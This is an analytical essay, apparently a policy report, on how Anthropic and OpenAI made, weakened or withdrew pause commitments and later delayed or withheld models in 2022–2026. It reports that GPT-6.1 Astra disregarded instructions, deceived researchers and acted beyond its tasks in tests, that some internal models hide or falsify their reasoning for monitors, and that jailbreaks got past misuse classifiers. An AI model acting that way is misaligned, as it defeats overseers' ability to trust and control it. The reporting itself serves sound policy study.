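New York's legislature tried to avoid that problem with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's approach, in which a developer's main duty is to publish a framework and follow it.

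### Why the clauses are vague

Vague stopping clauses could reflect the no-slowdown norm, since a company that never expects to pause has little reason to describe how it would. They could equally reflect uncertainty about when to stop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that leaving companies discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

Astra shows that the doubt can be real. The model scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI could not rely on the result because the flaws might have been in its training data. A framework that set a precise pass mark on that test would have been little use. OpenAI built a private test from 20 more recent flaws and had experts test the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. The company took more than three weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding.

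Scientific doubt explains only some of what companies leave open. A company can write down who can veto a training run without having a better test of hacking ability. Yet the typical framework falls furthest behind the best practice of its peers on governance, by 55 percentage points. The median company scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies could have fixed these omissions at any time. They may have wanted to keep their freedom, or they may not have got round to it.

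If the no-slowdown norm were shaping the frameworks, they should be vaguer about stopping than about other subjects. The grades don't clearly show that, because the frameworks are about as weak on most other subjects. Most companies scored 25 per cent or less on putting development on hold, but the median score for a whole framework was only 18 per cent. The best score on holds was 50 per cent, close to the 54 per cent that a company would get overall by copying the best practice on every subject.

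Some of the wording suggests a preference for speed. OpenAI's advisory group "will strive" to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and OpenAI writes in its list of changes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The first statement is a rule for choosing among adequate safeguards, and it would allow a long pause if nothing else worked. The second is closer to claiming that safety and speed never conflict, but "generally" leaves room for exceptions. An adviser who wanted to recommend a disruptive halt might still feel that such sentences wrongly place the burden of proof on those who want to stop.

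Escape clauses in these frameworks are better evidence that competition makes companies reluctant to pause than that a no-slowdown promise does. OpenAI's exception applies only when a rival has released a dangerous system first, whereas a company that feared only the embarrassment of breaking such a promise would want an exception whatever its rivals did. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before proceeding. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. It left the exact threshold open, which either competition or a promise could explain.

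Later revisions could help to show whether a company wrote vague clauses because it was unsure or because it wanted to avoid stopping. Uncertainty should shrink with experience, so an honest company would make its clauses more exact as its models approach a threshold. A company that wanted to avoid stopping would make them vaguer, since a clause doesn't restrict a company until it is about to apply. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which include vetoes and automatic pauses, were more exact and came just after a model had reached Critical. But they also followed a serious security incident, which could lead a company to tighten its rules whatever it had promised about speed. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

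For a better test, researchers could identify the companies that had publicly promised, before writing their frameworks, that safety would not slow them down. They could then check whether those companies scored worse on stopping than on equally uncertain matters, such as setting a risk tolerance. Comparing scores within each company would account for companies that are careless about everything. To account for lawyers' influence, the researchers could look separately at texts from before and after California began fining developers for breaking their own policies. With only twelve frameworks, the result would be rough, and it would not rule out reverse causation.

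## How Anthropic made and withdrew a commitment to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs, and has revised it eight times since. The February 2026 revision removed a commitment to pause. Outsiders know unusually well how that commitment affected the people inside the company who had to keep it, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, published a long personal account of its effects.

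### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment "if it couldn't implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level". The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Because the promise covered training, it could have stopped the company's research as well as its sales.

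Anthropic had promised to pause if it missed its safety standards, including those for ASL-4 and above, which it had deliberately left mostly undefined because nobody knew what safeguards such capable models would need.

When it replaced the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that staff would work faster on safeguards they needed before they could launch or train a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade rivals and governments to act. Finally, it had hoped that by the time models needed safeguards too hard for one company to build, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The promise to pause depended heavily on this last hope, because with government help Anthropic might never have had to stop alone.

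Anthropic loosened the policy twice before anything tested it. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more tests, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late, and said that the shorter interval forced its teams to hurry. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It gave a technical reason for each change, and kept the promise to pause throughout.

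### The third level takes effect

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because, as Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, but more powerful models had come out by the time trials in real laboratories ended.

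The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. They also included better protection against the theft of model weights. On 14 May, Anthropic amended the policy so that this protection no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal the weights. The amendment made the standard both clearer and easier to meet, so it could have been an honest clarification or a way of avoiding a pause.

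Anthropic says it did all this alone and at reasonable cost. The episode therefore shows that an if-then commitment can lead a company to build safeguards, but it gives little evidence of whether Anthropic would have stopped if the safeguards had not been ready.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall short. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

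The two lists differ most for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

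Anthropic thinks every developer at that point should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal its models and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete some exploratory security projects, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' alignment, look harder for weaknesses in its safeguards and publish reports for outside review. A company could do all of this and still fall far short of the industry-wide standard.

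Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company was often unsure whether a model had crossed one, and its own doubt made a weak argument for asking others to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments now gave priority to competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little headway.
- One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the security needed against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

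The first reason depends on the third, because ambiguity alone had not been a problem in 2025. Anthropic resolved its doubts that year by switching on safeguards it already had. At a higher level, the same caution would have required it to stop work because of a danger it could not demonstrate.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment in anticipation of it. The company considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would betray the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found such loose definitions harder to notice than an open withdrawal.

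In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must state whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

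An appendix still includes a promise to delay, conditional on what competitors do. In that appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
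| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these situations covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is the one Anthropic says it is preparing for.

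### The later revisions of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, but none of the revisions restored the general commitment. In April, after questions from readers, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table. Later in April, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

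Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the threshold for automated research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, but the tools double it. Half of the company's progress would then come from AI, but the overall rate would not change, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably stay steady rather than accelerate. The change makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it also discards an early sign that researchers have come to depend on AI. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

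### Where the commitment worked

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He thinks the old commitment succeeded where it set an ambitious but achievable goal.

His best example is defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers gave priority to classifiers that block such help largely because the policy required them. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the products and make them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle customers whose innocent requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade partner companies that sold access to the models to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate.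 Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would otherwise have achieved the same robustness, though he is unsure whether the goal was worth so much effort.

A critic commenting on his post questioned how much it had achieved, and estimated that about ten hours of work could defeat any model's safeguards. The critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which the strictest classifiers were not meant to cover. The team behind the example said it later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 person-hours, and that the hole was then patched. This evidence suggests that the safeguards delayed skilled attackers but did not reliably stop them.

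Security improved less clearly. Some staff thought ASL-3 should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others meant a lower standard that the company probably already met. The company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems. This is a sensible way to protect very large files, but Karnofsky worries that the company neglected ordinary security as a result.

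The new Roadmap offers an early check on his view that achievable goals work best. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work and might have built the system anyway, but its staff did finish a hard task without any threat that training would stop if they failed.

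### Where it distorted the assessment of risk

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds, those for ASL-4, within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a long pause or something close to one.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared when teams faced a standard that was impossible to meet. They could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security gradually and hope that slow AI progress or new regulation would spare them from meeting the standard. It compares this to a race, in which a runner gets a better time by trying to beat their own record than by trying to beat the world record.

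The prospect of a pause also put pressure on the people assessing risk. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. Declaring a threshold crossed could have severely damaged the company and, he thought, would have done the public little good. But he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable judgment.

This testimony is valuable because few people have described such pressure from inside an AI company, but it is one person's impression, and he identifies no assessment that came out wrong. He had wanted the change for a year, and a commenter pointed out that he stood to gain through marriage when Anthropic sold its shares to the public. However, admitting that Anthropic's risk assessments were under pressure doesn't flatter the company, and he could have argued for the new policy without saying so.

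Other records show that the assessments were subjective enough that assessors could have yielded to pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automated research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. This was a cautious response, but it required Anthropic to give up far less than a pause would have.

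If the threat of a pause had been distorting Anthropic's assessments, they should have become more candid once the company removed that threat. The evidence so far is mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report and draws on extensive private data. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Either some pressure remained after the commitment was withdrawn, or honest experts can disagree about where such a threshold lies.

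In November the company made the kind of finding that Karnofsky says it had been under pressure to avoid. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this finding on the future models it expected, but according to a document issued a day earlier, its newest released model had not met the threshold. A similar finding could have forced a long pause under the old policy. The finding brings the company close to the situation in the first row of the table, but the new policy requires a delay only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic would struggle to find that evidence, since Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

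The November finding fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would be more honest about risk once honesty had less serious consequences for them. But Anthropic announced the finding in a document for investors, where hiding an important fact can lead to lawsuits, and its models had improved since February. Any of these could explain why it announced the crossing.

### What policymakers want to know about speed

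In Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, officials "care enormously" about which safety practices are feasible without "unduly hurting the progress and speed of the AI industry", and they find it much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried. He once hoped that governments would be more likely to adopt an ambitious set of rules if companies agreed on it. He now puts more weight on companies adopting measures "that don't slow them down", which regulation could gradually make compulsory.

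This is close to the earlier rule that a company adopts only measures that don't slow it down. Karnofsky does not go that far, since he still wants companies to publish recommendations that would slow the industry. But a law based on practices that companies already found painless would rarely require anyone to wait. If companies later needed to stop, legislators would have no existing practice on which to model a pause.

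His strategy may still lead to more delays eventually, if a painless rule leads to a test result that justifies a delay. That depends on whether legislators see the painless measures as a first step or as all that safety requires.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The angriest objections came from people who had taken the 2023 policy as a binding promise. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The commenter had long argued that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. Employees had replied that the company was on track and ready to pause if it failed.

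Other people reportedly relied on these assurances. The critic recalls discussions in which people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI were warned that China would steal the model. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. Another commenter said that people had chosen careers because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had based important plans on it. Some reliance is plausible, since Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice Anthropic was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice.

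An Anthropic researcher defended an earlier statement that the policy made clear when the company would pause. The researcher argued that the statement was true of the text at the time, and that changing the text later did not make it false. The critic replied that if a website's operator assured a user that its privacy policy forbade sharing private messages, then changed the policy a week later and shared them, the user would rightly feel deceived. The critic has the stronger argument, because people who ask when a company will pause want to know what it will do, and the policy's wording matters to them only as evidence of that.

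Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He says that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that he would have wanted a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard people would find it to accept changes. But he points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This warning was similar to METR's escape clause, but milder. He also denies that the company could revise the policy at any time, since this revision took a year of effort.

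Karnofsky maintains that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies, which were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Critics quoted his earlier description of if-then commitments, in which he wrote that "if needed, we will delay" work until the safeguards are ready. He considers his past writing consistent with his present position, and says that he generally discussed escape clauses and expected the policies to work through regulation.

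One commenter, who did not claim to know what Karnofsky had believed, suggested a way to reconcile these positions. Karnofsky might have thought that Anthropic should not pause alone while others raced ahead, but still wanted the policy to say it would, because the threat of a pause made people work harder on safeguards. Such a promise is useful only until the company is required to pause. It also works only while the staff believe it, which may help explain why employees defended it so firmly.

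### Whether Anthropic should have waited, or said more

Karnofsky's post also explains why the company did not keep the commitment until it was about to take effect. He says the old policy was already distorting daily work, and teams could not follow an achievable plan and an unachievable one at the same time. He also argues that a last-minute change would have shown other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Rivals could easily have drawn the same lesson from the change in February. One commenter worried that once no company had to show that its models were safe, going without such proof would become standard in the industry.

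He thinks pausing alone would have achieved little. Without evidence that could convince others, Anthropic would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would probably have found it easier to raise money and hire staff. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, and has written a private document about the circumstances that might call for one. But he has little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a sound commitment in advance.

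Other critics objected that the company treated politics as something it could not influence. One argued that political will depends partly on what AI companies say, and that Amodei had made a pause seem not worth considering. This commenter wanted Anthropic to announce that a pause was possible and desirable and that the world should work towards one. A defender replied that, in the new policy, Anthropic already tells governments what the whole industry would need to do and invites outsiders to judge its claims. A third commenter answered that voluntary reports would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.

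Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies". One reader wished he had not put this sentence two-thirds of the way through a very long post. Another questioned his claim that no regulation came close to requiring pauses, because the European Union's code of practice tells companies to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But the code lets companies define acceptable risk, which may be why it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its commitment.

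Over the following months, the company's public statements moved towards the critics on what governments should do, but it did not renew its promise to stop alone. By June it was calling for a coordinated pause mechanism. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October Roadmap planned a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

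The first critic also rejected the whole strategy of asking for conditional promises, declaring if-then commitments dead and urging people to campaign for immediate limits. Karnofsky replied that if politicians would not support a conditional pause, their reluctance was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate one. His reply is persuasive about the politics of early 2026, but it does not answer the complaint that his own side had told those politicians they did not need to decide yet.

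### Competition, speed and the withdrawn promise

Most of the documentary evidence suggests that Anthropic withdrew the commitment because of competition. Anthropic explains the change by what would happen if it stopped and others did not, and it kept a promise to delay if it has a clear lead. A company that mainly feared seeming slow would have had reason to drop that promise too. However, the promise barely constrains Anthropic in a close race, so keeping it is weak evidence of what the company would do.

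The evidence that messaging had an effect is weaker. Karnofsky shows that officials' concern about speed influences which safeguards companies offer them, and he expected that a company that paused would look foolish. Years of assurances that safety need not slow AI could have encouraged both the concern and the ridicule he expected. But he attributes that ridicule to the political environment and the lack of convincing evidence, and officials may care about speed for economic or military reasons unrelated to those assurances.

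None of the explanations for the withdrawal mentions an earlier promise that safety would not slow Anthropic down. The company had publicly promised that it would slow down for safety, and still concluded that it could not accept the consequences of keeping that promise. A developer can therefore become unwilling to commit to a pause without having promised that safety would not slow it down. This one case does not rule out that such a promise could make a reluctant developer more reluctant.

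The history suggests that a promise can affect a company before anyone has to keep it. Anthropic's commitment led the company to build classifiers and, if Karnofsky is right, put pressure on assessors, although the company never had to pause and eventually withdrew the commitment. A no-slowdown promise could also influence which tests people propose and what they report. Its effect on assessors would probably be weaker, because an alarming result would risk embarrassing the chief executive, a smaller threat than the years of work the company could have lost under the old policy.

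The people most upset by the withdrawal were safety researchers and campaigners, who could criticise Anthropic but could not force it to reverse the decision. Assurances about speed are mainly for investors and governments, which can withhold money or impose rules. A company might therefore find it easier to abandon a promise to pause than a promise not to pause. Anthropic also spent a year on its revision. Managers who have to make a decision within weeks could be bound far more easily by a formal promise that takes that long to change than by a remark in an interview.

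Anthropic withdrew its commitment before any model had triggered a pause, so the case shows a company refusing to commit in advance to pausing, rather than refusing to pause when danger appears. Nine months later, without such a commitment, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

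## Decisions to delay or withhold a model

Anthropic's six-week delay was the latest of several that AI companies disclosed in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and cancelled a launch in September. Both companies also held models back in 2022, before anyone talked about pacing. OpenAI has launched other models despite doubts among its staff.

### Early holds and hurried launches

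Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, the company said it had preferred to use Claude for safety research first and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up most of a year of sales and the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. It had no published safety framework at the time, so nothing obliged it to wait. But it waited only until rivals had nearly caught up, when withholding Claude no longer kept such abilities from the public.

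OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, saying that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. It is hard to say how much of this was a delay, because post-training also makes a model more useful, and OpenAI would have needed some of those months anyway. Microsoft was also running GPT-4 in Bing by February 2023, a month before the official launch.

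OpenAI was less patient with GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to keep its launch date, and that some safety staff felt pressured. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. The updated model flattered people excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

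A launch date explains the haste in 2024, and good results with users explain the decision in 2025. A promise that safety would not cause delays could have added to the pressure, but neither explanation depends on such a promise.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

OpenAI had less freedom to continue in August 2026 because its framework required a halt at the Critical threshold, and the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave this and the July break-in at Hugging Face as the reasons for slowing down.

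Public opinion also added pressure. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that the employees' letter of late July, which Amodei also signed, drew the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. OpenAI's pause three weeks later partly answered that complaint.

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. On 7 August it said it would halt any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that a two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

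*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI later said pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt it competitively. The new safeguards will also keep using resources. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a task that needs 100 chips would need roughly another 20 for monitoring.

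*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, describes scepticism about OpenAI's two-week training pause. Some people online suspected marketing, and others wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. Investors were already unhappy, because OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown by 18 per cent to $6.7 billion while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. A company in that position has a motive to invent an excuse for a delay, although the delay itself would also be especially damaging. The July attack was public and serious, so the safety explanation is more believable here than it would be for a delay with no known incident behind it.

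According to the same report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. His comment is the closest thing in these cases to a no-slowdown promise. OpenAI was assuring customers about its next launches while announcing a slowdown. Astra went on sale about two weeks later.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns behind the delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.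 Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

Jain describes the kind of conflict that would not occur if the general claim about safety and speed were true. The persistence that made GPT-6.1 better at its work apparently also made it harder to control, so OpenAI could not simply add a filter and launch on time.

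By then Altman had been talking about slowing down for weeks. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. He then publicly endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. The GPT-6.1 announcement came a day before technology executives were to meet President Trump, when a show of restraint would have been useful. This context may have affected how openly OpenAI discussed the test results, though it doesn't make them less real.

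The cancellation probably did OpenAI little harm. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers who would have received GPT-6.1 in October waited about two to six weeks longer for an improved Astra. However, OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1, which it had already paid to train, rather than postponing it.

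OpenAI has also said that its stricter requirements could slow its releases in general. The requirements, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), include containing models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them and guarding against misuse after release. Outsiders would find a general slowdown harder to check than a cancelled launch, since they rarely know the planned release dates.

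### Anthropic's delays in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Neither its policy nor an incident made the delay necessary. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

Anthropic is using the delay to look for vulnerabilities, build restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean its training data and replace outside software with its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan adds that it had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. If those people stay in their new jobs, the transfers could keep slowing Anthropic after the delay ends.

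The six-week delay equals about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is between about an eighth and nearly a quarter of such a lead. However, smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models already on sale, so customers lose nothing immediately. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

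The timing made the delay easier to afford. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. They closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei published the details, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. With plenty of money and an angry safety community, Anthropic had good reason to delay, whatever it had said before about speed.

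Anthropic disclosed two other decisions in the same essay, which some news coverage confused with the training delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly.

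The release hold had a condition attached, so it was a pause in the full sense, although it covered releases and not training. It also cost the company sales, whereas postponing a training run mainly affects sales months later. Without dates, however, outsiders cannot tell how much the company lost.

The last measure is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, but argues that even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a model before it is used to build the next one. The wait is an experiment, and it ends after 14 days unless someone decides to extend it, even if researchers find something alarming on day 13.

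### Staff doubts about unreleased models

A week before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources told Axios about the problem, saying that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

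An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security, apparently the same delay Amodei described six days later.

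The sources were anonymous, "many" is imprecise, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a large group for a story of this kind, and neither company disputed in its response that its models were hard to control.

Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would reduce sales more than any other kind of withholding, but it need not slow research, because a company could withhold every new model and still use each one to build the next. An Anthropic mathematician, for instance, used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

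Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That fear would make sense even at a company that had never said anything about whether safety slows progress.

### The cases compared

| Decision | Earlier public position | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds the first Claude, 2022 | No safety framework yet | Wish to use it for safety research first | Most of a year |
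| OpenAI holds GPT-4, 2022–23 | No safety framework yet | Safety work before launch | Seven months, partly ordinary refinement |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Promise to halt at the Critical threshold | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for some runs, longer for the largest |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Altman's support for pacing | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Never released |
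| Anthropic holds back releases and limits staff use, 2026 | Support for pacing, if the holds began after July | Weak misuse classifiers and monitoring | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | Amodei's call for slower progress | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | Amodei's call for slower progress | AI speeding up its own development | 14 days for each frontier-advancing model |

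The companies made all these decisions themselves. The American government caused other delays in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government approved access to OpenAI's model customer by customer. These delays are evidence about the government's willingness to stop a model, but only weak evidence about the companies' willingness.

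Anthropic's training delay counts against a simple version of the claim, in which a company that speaks against pausing can no longer slow down. Nine months after it withdrew its commitment, Anthropic delayed a major training run, though no rule required it to. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay in which he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", so a chief executive can evidently reject pausing in general and still accept a particular delay.

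But the case is a poor test of the claim. Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause, which is different from promising that safety would never slow it down. Its leaders had also spent months calling for slower progress, as had OpenAI's by the time it withheld GPT-6.1. If public messages influence later decisions, these should have made a delay easier, because a company that called for restraint and then rushed ahead would have looked hypocritical, and critics had already told the industry to stop itself. The order of events fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the summer's security incidents led executives both to call for slower progress and to slow down.

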